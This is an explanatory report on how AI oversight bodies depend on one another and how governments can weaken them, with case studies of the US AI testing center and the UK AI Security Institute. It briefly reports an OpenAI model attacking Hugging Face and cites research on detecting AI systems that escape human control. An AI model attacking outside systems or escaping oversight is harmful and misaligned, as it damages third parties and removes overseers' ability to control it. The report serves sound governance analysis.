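# How AI oversight institutions depend on one another and how easily they can be weakened

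## What AI oversight bodies do and how they can depend on one another

AI oversight bodies are public or private organizations, independent of the companies that develop artificial intelligence, that check those companies and the systems they build. Some test AI models for dangerous abilities or inspect a developer's safety procedures; others can fine a developer or keep its product off the market. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that escape human control, describes a patchwork of partly overlapping instruments, with no single end-to-end control system.

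This division of labour raises the questions of whether the bodies rely on one another for legitimacy and the means to do their work, and how quickly a government can weaken or close them. A body has legitimacy when developers, courts, politicians and the public accept that its findings deserve action. The government usually provides a public oversight body's budget and chooses its leaders, and that same government may favour a company the body finds at fault. AI oversight has a short record on both questions, much shorter than those of financial audit, nuclear licensing and anti-corruption work.

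### The kinds of body

A safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI models. Bollinger and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Araujo, Fort and Guest, conclude that the first institutes, in the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, cannot impose sanctions or force a developer to pause a release. Leading developers trust the UK institute enough to let it test models before release, a level of access that Bollinger and colleagues say no other independent body has achieved. Because this access depends on the developers' goodwill, the institute has a reason to go easy on them.

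A private auditor examines a developer's systems or procedures and gives an opinion on them. A contract or law determines what the auditor can see. The auditor can refuse to give a favourable opinion, but it cannot order the developer to change anything. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government has licensed or designated to assess AI systems or developers.

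A licensing authority is a public body that decides who may operate a facility or system, or who may act as an auditor. It can refuse permission, withdraw it, or attach conditions to it, but it has no power over anyone whose activity doesn't require permission. In accreditation, which is closely related to licensing, the authority attests to an auditor's competence.

A regulator enforces a law, which typically lets it demand documents, order changes and impose fines. It cannot act on a danger the law does not cover, and courts can overturn its orders. One agency may do several oversight jobs. Nuclear regulators, for example, both license plants and inspect them.

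### What mutual reinforcement could mean

The idea that oversight bodies reinforce one another contains three claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

The capacity claim is that one body supplies another with what it needs to work: staff, money, technical methods or access to models. A regulator with few engineers could use a safety institute's tests, and a regulator with the power to demand data could give the institute access that no longer depends on companies' goodwill. Bollinger and colleagues find that the bodies with a mandate to oversee AI often lack the technical means and information to detect a loss of control, while developers and cloud providers hold the most informative signals and have no duty to share them. They propose an international monitoring body that would rely on safety institutes for access to companies' private data. Their evidence, a literature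 review and 14 expert interviews, can establish that oversight bodies lack capacity but cannot show that sharing it between them would solve the problem.

Jeremy Pope of Transparency International, an anti-corruption organization, developed a similar idea much earlier. In his "national integrity system", the legislature, the courts, watchdog agencies, the press and others are pillars that carry a common load. Transparency International's *Everything you ever wanted to know about corruption*, a 2001 notice, explains that when one pillar is weak, its share of the load moves to the others, until the whole structure begins to topple. For example, if the police and prosecutors are corrupt, cases never reach honest judges, who sit in "splendid isolation" and achieve little.

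Even when an oversight body does its work well, its effect can depend on other institutions. A safety institute may find that a model gives real help to someone planning an attack, but nothing will follow unless a regulator, a court or the developer acts on the finding. The political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell made this point about government watchdogs in *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies* (1998). He used "horizontal accountability" for the oversight of state agencies by other state agencies with the legal power, and the will, to act against unlawful conduct, as distinct from the "vertical" kind that elections and a free press provide. He argued that such agencies "can only rarely be effective in isolation". A watchdog's report may move public opinion, but in major cases its effect normally depends on the courts, or on a legislature willing to consider impeachment. He also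 cited the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who held that an official's authority depends less on the official's own powers than on the ability to mobilize other centres of power.

The third claim is that one body can protect another by making it politically riskier to attack. If a regulator's rules refer to an institute's tests, closing the institute disrupts the regulator and every company that has prepared for those tests. Other bodies can also warn legislators or go to court. O'Donnell held that an autonomous institution needs other actors to respect its boundaries, and still others to defend those boundaries when someone crosses them. But he doubted that help would come, because other agencies' incentives to resist an unlawful act by the executive are "not obvious". An agency that defends another risks its own budget and leadership.

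Two rival possibilities suggest the opposite. The first is complacency, where people tolerate weakness in the other bodies because one exists. A legislature may leave its regulator short of engineers because a safety institute already tests models, and the institute may skip a test because it assumes that auditors perform it. Bollinger and colleagues cite Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who drew on 43 runs of a simulation exercise about AI competition and found that policymakers' early attention to safety tended to lapse once they had taken some first action. Players in an exercise have less at stake than ministers do, so the result makes complacency plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

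The second alternative is common fate, in which institutions fail together because they depend on the same authority. If one executive appoints the regulator's head, funds the safety institute and controls the authority that licenses auditors, a single decision by that executive can disable all of them, and the links between them do not protect them. Pope's pillars have this weakness too. Alan Doig and Stephanie McIvor, who compiled audits of 19 countries for a conference in The Hague in May 2001, found that pillars suffered from failings in other pillars and, above all, from illicit political influence.

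More than one of these possibilities can be true at once, but each has different observable effects. If the capacity claim is right, damage to one body should make another's work worse. If protection is real, governments should hesitate longer before attacking a well-connected body than an isolated one, or give up more often. If there is complacency, budgets or effort elsewhere should fall after a new body opens. If the bodies share a common fate, attacks should cluster within a short time under one administration.

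O'Donnell and Pope give reasons to expect oversight bodies to depend on one another, but little proof that building networks of them works. Transparency International's *Confronting Corruption* (2000), the handbook in which Pope set out his system, records wide agreement on the approach but acknowledges that success stories "remain largely elusive". The political scientists Crisp, Moreno and Shugart reject the approach itself. As summarized in adambrown.info's *Crisp, Moreno, and Shugart*, they argue that one agent cannot hold another to account and that only the principal they both serve can. In a democracy that principal is the electorate, so if voters do not punish misconduct, a new watchdog is just another agent that cannot hold the others to account. O'Donnell conceded part of this when he wrote that horizontal accountability depends to a significant degree on vertical accountability.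 The argument is most damaging to the claim that oversight bodies protect one another, because if voters do not care that one is closed, the others may have little political pressure to apply.

Unlike the agencies O'Donnell describes, which watch the state, AI oversight bodies mostly watch private companies. A government has an obvious motive to attack an agency that is investigating it, but it may leave AI oversight bodies alone for years and attack them only when their findings obstruct something it wants.

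### Chains and substitutes

Having several oversight bodies protects a country more if they can stand in for one another. The classic defence of having more organizations than strictly necessary is "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap" (1969), by Martin Landau, a scholar of public administration. It opens with an emergency landing he had lived through. The rudder had failed in some way, but the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft, because an airliner is "a very redundant system". Landau wanted administrators, who tended to regard any overlap between agencies as waste, to see it as engineers do. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military purchasing, quotes the theorem he took from the mathematician John von Neumann, that the probability of failure falls exponentially as spare parts are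 added one at a time. The post also gives the reverse case, in which a process with 100 steps, each 99% reliable and all necessary, succeeds only 36.6% of the time.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country has five oversight bodies, and each has a 10% chance of losing its function in a given year, independently of the others. If oversight needs all five, it survives the year with probability 0.9^5, or about 0.59. If the five are full substitutes, so that any one is enough, oversight fails only when all five fail, and its probability of surviving the year is 1 − 0.1^5, or 0.99999.

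A single event, such as a hostile government's decision to end AI oversight, could also disable all five together. If there is a separate 5% chance of such an event, each result is multiplied by 0.95, because oversight survives only if the event doesn't happen.

| What oversight needs | Separate risks only | With a 5% shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| All five bodies | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Any three of the five | 0.99 | 0.94 |
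| Any one body | 0.99999 | 0.95 |

The shared risk makes little difference to the chain, because the separate risks already account for most of its chance of failure. For the substitutes, the shared risk accounts for almost all of the chance of failure, raising it from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 20. Adding bodies cannot lower the shared risk, so going from two substitutes to five raises the survival probability only from about 0.94 to 0.95. Halving the shared risk would raise it to about 0.965 with only two substitutes. Over a four-year term, if nobody rebuilds a lost body and the risks stay constant, the survival probability falls to 0.10 for the chain and 0.81 for the substitutes.

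Oversight bodies of different kinds mostly depend on one another and cannot take over each other's work. A fine cannot replace a test, and a test changes little if no one acts on it. Bodies of the same kind are closer to substitutes. A second auditor can take over from the first, and an institute abroad may be able to test the same model. A country with one institute, one licensing authority and one regulator therefore has several oversight bodies but little redundancy. The risk of bodies being weakened together should also be lower if they sit in different countries or answer to different branches of government, since no single executive controls them all.

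The arithmetic treats each body's 10% risk of being useless as fixed, whereas the claims about reinforcement imply that it could change. Protection would lower each body's risk while its neighbours still function. If it cut the risk to 5%, the chain's chance of survival, including the shared risk, would rise from 0.56 to about 0.74. Complacency would raise each body's risk. If the risk doubled to 20%, the chain's chance of survival before any shared risk would fall from 0.59 to 0.33, while the figure for the substitutes would still exceed 0.999. Where one body depends on another for capacity, failure can also spread between them, so the assumption that they fail independently no longer holds.

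Engineers know this last problem well. *Redundancy, Spares and Repairs*, university course notes on fault-tolerant systems, warns that dependent failures can become more critical than designers anticipated. A DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems so that it could lose one, but in 1989 it lost all three when its tail engine broke apart. Downer (2009), in *When failure is an option*, uses the regulation of aviation to argue that relying on redundancy leads regulators to predict imperfectly how systems behave in practice.

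Unlike a rudder, an oversight body can be attacked deliberately. A government that wants to disable a chain of bodies can target the weakest one, so the average risk per body understates the danger. The example also counts only whether bodies survive, and a surviving body can still be wrong. Landau thought overlap helped with this problem. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his view that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. Two institutes that test the same model by different methods may disagree, which gives both a reason to check their results. But more bodies can also mean more false alarms. Bednar (2012), in *Redundancy*, a chapter on the safeguards that hold federations together, points out that a safeguard can punish too often as well as too rarely. If each of five bodies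 independently had a 10% chance of wrongly penalizing a developer in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 41%. Wrongful penalties give a hostile government an argument for closing the body that imposed them.

### How governments interfere, and how fast

Executive interference occurs when a president, minister or government uses its powers over an oversight body to steer or disable it. O'Donnell observed that presidents who regard such bodies as a nuisance tend to ignore them in the short term and to eliminate, co-opt or neutralize them in the longer term. He added that leaders such as Alberto Fujimori in Peru, Boris Yeltsin in Russia and Carlos Menem in Argentina were skilled at using divide and conquer to break up networks of agencies. Governments can interfere through the following powers.

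| Means | What the government does | What the body loses |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal and appointment | Removes leaders, leaves seats empty or installs loyalists | The ability to take decisions, or the will to take unwelcome ones |
| Budget | Cuts, delays or withholds money | Staff, equipment and outside contracts |
| Staffing | Freezes hiring, lays people off or moves them to other work | Expertise and the trust of those who supplied information |
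| Mandate | Narrows the body's duties or gives it new ones | Authority over the matters it was watching |
| Publication control | Delays, edits or blocks reports | Influence on everyone who would have acted on the findings |
| Closure | Abolishes the body or merges it into another | Its separate existence |

Private auditors do not report to a minister, but a government can still influence them through the authority that licenses them or by dropping the rule that requires developers to hire them.

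Legal safeguards usually block some of these routes and leave others open. For-cause removal protection allows an official to be dismissed only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty or misconduct, but it does not protect the body's budget. Codification writes a body's existence and duties into a statute so that only the legislature can abolish it, though its seats can still be left empty. A body's formal independence can therefore differ from its actual independence, and researchers have measured both across many agencies.

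The speed of an attack is the time from the first hostile act to the loss of function. A hostile act is any use of the means above to steer or disable the body. A body has lost its function when it can no longer perform its main task, whether that is testing, auditing, licensing or enforcement. Legal abolition may come much later or never. For example, if a five-member board needs three members to take a decision, a president can disable it in a day by dismissing three of them, even though the statute that created it still stands and the remaining staff still draw their salaries. The US government's AI testing center also lost functions without being abolished.

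The start and end of the interval can both be hard to date. Governments rarely announce a hostile purpose, and a budget cut that affects every agency may or may not conceal one. A body can also lose its ability to function over months as experienced people leave, so that it stops working on no single day. If a court later reinstates dismissed members, the ruling ends the outage but doesn't change how quickly the attack disabled the body, because the body wasn't monitoring developers in the meantime.

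## The US government's AI testing center, 2023–2026

The US government's AI testing center is a small office that measures what advanced AI models can do and how dangerous they are. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026. Like other safety institutes, it depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models.

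Between April and November 2026, the center lost two directors, stopped publishing its assessments and came under closer White House control. Nobody closed it or cut its budget. No law seems to have prevented these changes, because Congress has never passed a statute that establishes the center, sets its duties or protects its leaders.

### Creation and first renaming

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the Commerce Department created the institute at his direction the following month. An executive order is an instruction to the executive branch that a later president can revoke without Congress. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. This removed the order on which the institute was founded, but did not require the department to close it. In June 2026, FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, noted that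 the institute still "lacks a formal authorization from Congress".

By the time Trump took office, the institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, both signed in 2024, and led a taskforce on national security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Security Agency (NSA) among the members. The taskforce is an example of oversight bodies sharing capacity, and it was still expanding in May 2026.

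Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He also changed the center's mandate, as he now wanted it to "enhance" American innovation as well as evaluate it. A secretary can make such changes alone when no statute defines an office's purpose.

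Observers expected the center to turn from safety to acceleration, but it kept testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May 2026.

### April to June 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center, but he was out four days later. A department official told Mitchell that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department "decided to move in a different direction". But according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk, a government technology outlet, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then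 in a dispute with the company, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

By both accounts, the government used its power to appoint and dismiss, and no statute gave the director a fixed term or limited the grounds for removal. The motive is less clear, because a director who has just left a company that the center tests has a real conflict of interest, but the reported objection was to Anthropic in particular. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took the job instead.

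The center's position at first improved under Fall. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed government scientists to test models before and after release. The department had also renegotiated the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI action plan. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported that the old address showed an error message on 11 May and later redirected to the center's own site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the deletion. It may not have been deliberate, but if it was, it was a mild form of publication control. There is no sign that the agreements themselves lapsed.

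The center then lost part of its remit to other agencies. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention the center. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work the center was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report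 summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Giving the work to more than one agency could have added redundancy, but the same administration had weakened both the existing tester and CISA, one of the agencies it chose to lead the new process. This was a small case of common fate. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described CISA as "in tatters". The administration had cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, and the agency had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office.

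In the same report, published on 9 June, the Journal said that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The center was to keep testing models internally and sharing results with other agencies. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and a White House spokeswoman who responded to its questions mentioned only a "whole-of-government effort".

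Officials had a respectable reason for a pause, because they worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed account of what a model can do might show an attacker which one to use. This reason is weaker for the center's assessments of Chinese models, which were a large part of its public work. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, raised the point with Cairncross and with Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, he credited the center with exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models, so that American businesses could avoid them, and asked the administration to let it publish "to the extent possible".

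The pause has also lasted longer than its stated purpose seems to require. The order gave agencies 60 days, until about 1 August, to set up the testing process and the voluntary framework, but the center was still not publishing its research in November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. However, Representative Ro Khanna complained in August that the center had stopped publishing information on content manipulation in its latest work on Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). This suggests that the center was still releasing some work.

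### The decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

In early summer 2026 the administration made two decisions of the kind a testing center is meant to inform. The Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of their offensive cyber capabilities. The models went offline, and the department lifted the controls after about two weeks. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

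The center had only a peripheral part in either decision, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July analysis by the AI policy publication Transformer. The center's staff appear to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle between people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Politico named seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, and none of them worked at the center. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

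Some of these people had little background in the subject. Wiles, a political strategist, did not usually handle day-to-day AI policy, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). She was receptive to Bessent's worry about what Mythos could do to the financial sector and helped reopen communication with Anthropic. The two then pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access.

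Technical work seems to have counted for more once the administration wanted a way to lift the controls. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick's department led the technical discussions on how users could bypass the models' safeguards, and the NSA, Cairncross and two other offices took part. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the center's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the best evidence that the center's tests helped to get the controls lifted, but it comes from the company that benefited. Because the center's own reports were on hold, the public learned of its verdict from Anthropic and could not check whether the center had attached any reservations.

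The center is weak because no federal official or developer is legally required to listen to it. Its findings matter only when someone more powerful wants to use them, much as O'Donnell argued about watchdogs that work in isolation. The center also seems to have contributed less to the developers' own safety work than it might have. Transformer found that the reports OpenAI and Anthropic published with these models listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK's safety institute but none found by the center.

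In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV noted that the named participants included the Commerce Department but not the center.

### A vacant post and a move toward the White House

Fall resigned around 20 July, after about three months as director. He has given no public reason, and there is no evidence that anyone forced him out. The government left the post without a permanent director. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the center's acting director and still held both jobs in November.

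The same week the post became vacant, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, and members of Congress cited the attack as a reason to strengthen the center. MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity* (2026) reported that in early August a group of Democratic senators asked the White House to explain how it assessed advanced models and limited access to them. On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick that the center had been "unable to maintain the stable leadership" its mission required.

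The center was renamed a second time because President Trump told the executive branch to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the institute's web page on AI, had its new title by 30 September 2026, when staff last edited it, and by 12 October news reports were using the name CAISSI. Unlike the renaming of 2025, this one came with no announced change to the center's duties.

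On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI, days after developers had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names three other leaders:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
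- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management

They report to Trump and Wiles, and none of the four comes from the Commerce Department. The force's announced tasks are to keep the United States ahead in AI and to deal with companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but told MeriTalk that "we still do not know what authority this new role will have", or whether it covers safety standards and reviews of advanced models. On 5 November the Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which will work with Clayton against foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The department's task force has no announced role in testing models.

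Meanwhile, the center was moving closer to the president's staff. The administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report by the technology news site The Information that Reuters summarized and CNA carried on 12 October. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center six months earlier, or around April, the month Burns arrived and left. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run the center when he told it to stop publishing, and the two men Budd wrote to were its co-managers.

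The Associated Press reported on 8 November that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. It is unclear whether this was a looser form of the planned transfer or a separate arrangement. In either case, the Commerce Department kept the center on its organization chart while control over the staff shifted elsewhere.

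Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings inconvenient for the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which favours executive discretion and secrecy and pushes aside concerns such as privacy and consumer protection. The same administration had already stopped the center's reports, which gives the fear some basis, but nobody has yet produced an example of officials changing a finding.

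Others think the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where decisions are made. The events of the summer support this argument, because most of the people who decided on Mythos and GPT-5.6 were in or near the White House, while the center's director was not. Kratsios, one of the officials who would gain control, told a House hearing in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources".

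Both could prove right, since a center can gain influence over decisions while losing its freedom to contradict the people who make them. The signs to look for are whether the center resumes publishing, whether its budget grows, and whether it ever reports a serious fault in a model that the White House wants released. As of early November, it had not resumed publishing and its annual allocation was still $10 million.

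### How long it took

The time between the first hostile act and the Journal's 9 June report that the center had stopped publishing depends on which act counts as the first. Counting from the revocation of Biden's order gives 505 days, which is too long because the center continued to test, publish and sign up developers for most of that time. Burns's removal is a better starting point, even if officials acted more against his former employer than against the center. Mitchell reported his replacement on 23 April, 47 days before the Journal's report. The June executive order came one week before the report.

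These figures don't measure how quickly the government could have acted. The center stopped publishing because officials told it to, and such an instruction can take effect the same day. Most of the seven weeks passed between separate decisions, when officials had no resistance to overcome.

The center lost its public voice in those weeks, but it kept doing its main task, which is testing. Two sources told Transformer in July that testing and research were continuing, and no report since then has contradicted them. By the strict measure, then, the center was still functioning on 8 November, 199 days after the news of Burns's replacement. However, it had no permanent director, and outsiders had little means of judging how well it was functioning.

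OpenAI called for a stronger center in the week before the Journal's report, Budd objected within 17 days of the report, and Democrats in both chambers followed. Their support shows that the center had legitimacy with developers and with both parties. But the White House can ignore a senator's letter with little consequence, and five months after the halt this support had not restored publication. That counts against the claim that well-connected bodies are hard to attack.

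### Money and the codification bill

The center faced interference even without budget cuts. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts its funding at $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer puts the amount available in 2026 at about $15 million, because the center also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The UK institute's budget is roughly eight times the $10 million figure or six times the $15 million figure. Kratsios told the July hearing that the experts the center needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

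H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would put the center into law and authorize more money for it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June, nine days after the Journal's report, and Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, was among its first sponsors (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later (AIP, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). In early August, Modern Action, which tracks bills in Congress, still listed that vote as the latest action. The bill will lapse unless the full House and the Senate pass it before the new Congress sits in January 2027.

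The text before the House Science Committee, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), authorizes $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress must still appropriate the money each year. Obernolte thinks the center will need closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. Transformer's sources say instead that a House rule capped the authorization at $20 million and blocked the larger figure before anyone formally introduced it. An earlier draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have authorized $100 million a year for three years and had the center license private AI auditors.

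The bill would require the Commerce Secretary to establish the center within NIST and its director to evaluate AI systems under voluntary agreements with developers. It would also let the secretary hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries up to the vice president's, which addresses Kratsios's complaint about recruitment. To address the center's absence from the summer's decisions, the bill would give the director a place in any White House interagency process on AI policy and allow the director to send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. It contains no penalty for officials who exclude the director.

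Two other provisions limit how much the center could help the rest of the oversight system. The director would have no regulatory or enforcement power, which the House Science Committee presented as a merit of the bill when it passed. Federal, state and local governments also could not use information that a developer shares with the center to regulate that developer's related activities. This second restriction gives developers a reason to cooperate, but it also blocks the main way a safety institute could add to a regulator's capacity, since the regulator could not act on what the developer had disclosed for the tests.

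The bill leaves open which part of government should eventually house the center. It allows but does not require the commerce secretary to study whether to move the center to another Commerce agency or make it a separate agency within the department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State departments, because the Commerce Department's mission to promote economic growth can conflict with safety. Such a move would need further legislation.

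Codification would prevent officials from closing the center through an internal decision like the one Lutnick used to rename it. This protection would be temporary, because the provisions expire five years after enactment and a later government that disliked the center could let them lapse. The bill would have done much less against the steps the administration has actually taken.

| Date | Step | Means | Would H.R. 9363 have prevented it? |
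|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes the founding order | Mandate | No, but the center would have kept a legal basis |
| June 2025 | Lutnick renames the center and shifts its purpose | Mandate | Partly, since its name and duties would be in law |
| April 2026 | Burns leaves after four days | Dismissal and appointment | No |
| May 2026 | The department deletes the testing announcement | Publication control | No |
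| 2 June 2026 | Trump puts three other agencies in charge of classified cyber tests | Mandate | No, but the director would have had a right to take part |
| By 9 June 2026 | Officials halt public reports | Publication control | Probably not |
| From July 2026 | The post of director has no permanent holder | Dismissal and appointment | No, since the three-month deadline covers only the first appointment |
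| October 2026 | White House plans to take three senior officials | Staffing | No |
| By November 2026 | Staff report informally to a White House office | Staffing | No |

The halt to public reports is the least certain entry. Under the bill, the director "may" publish evaluations at their discretion, so a director who wanted to publish could cite a legal power to decide. But the Commerce Secretary appoints the director and could dismiss a defiant one, because the bill doesn't require cause for removal. The bill also doesn't require the director to publish evaluations. To prevent a repeat of June 2026, Congress would have to require publication, with an exception for dangerous details, and make the director harder to remove.

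## The UK AI Security Institute and the international network of institutes

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models for the British government. It opened in November 2023, the same month as the US center, and has the same two legal weaknesses: no statute establishes it, and developers don't have to let it test their models. In 2026 the White House halted the center's public reports, while British ministers gave the institute more money and asked it to publish a warning it had sent to the prime minister. But that September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute.

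### A research group inside a ministry

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Civil Service World's *Spending Review* calls it a directorate, which is a division of a ministry. The law firm Osborne Clarke expected it to become an arm's length body, with more distance from ministers (*Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*, 2025). That does not seem to have happened, as the institute's website still placed it in the department on 30 November 2026, the date of a letter from its two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

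Becoming a separate agency would not have protected the institute much without a statute. Between November 2025 and April 2026, DSIT absorbed two executive agencies, one for broadband and one for space (DSIT, 2026).

The UK government has allocated the institute £240 million for 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. Parliament approves the department's spending in large totals. In its memorandum on the 2026–27 budget, DSIT (2026) does not list the institute separately in the main tables, and it notes that allocations may change during the year as ministers redeploy spare money. A minister could probably shrink the institute without a parliamentary vote on the change. So far ministers have expanded it instead. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the October 2026 budget would give the institute a further £120 million.

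DSIT says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, has access agreements with the major developers and employs over 100 technical staff. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer can decline to give the institute access to a particular model.

The institute also has close ties to the centre of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advised the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer. A year later the government gave Leung two more posts (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Transformer says the institute has more influence across government than the US center, partly because it works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. Critics of the US center's move toward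 the White House fear that it will silence the center. The British institute has been close to the prime minister's office for some time and still publishes, so closeness alone does not explain the halt at the US center.

### The change of name and remit in 2025

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then science secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), presented its work as part of safeguarding national security. The announcement, reproduced in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, promised a new team on criminal misuse and a deeper partnership with the national security community. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* lists the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory among the partners.

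*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six arrangements for governing AI, reports that the UK AI Security Institute's remit no longer covers bias, discrimination or broader harms to society. Rost argues that the change also shut out the civil society groups that worked on those subjects.

Kyle didn't need a vote to make the change, and neither did Howard Lutnick when he renamed the US center four months later. In both countries, the responsible minister decided the testing body's purpose. But the British change was narrower than the new name might suggest, because the institute kept working on the loss of human control over AI. In their November 2026 letter, the directors told the prime minister that no reliable evidence showed that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham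 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

### How much larger it is than the US center

The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the US center's budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer reports that the UK institute has "almost six times" the funding and more than three times the staff of the US center. The funding ratios differ mostly because the US figure is $10 million without the center's temporary loan and about $15 million with it.

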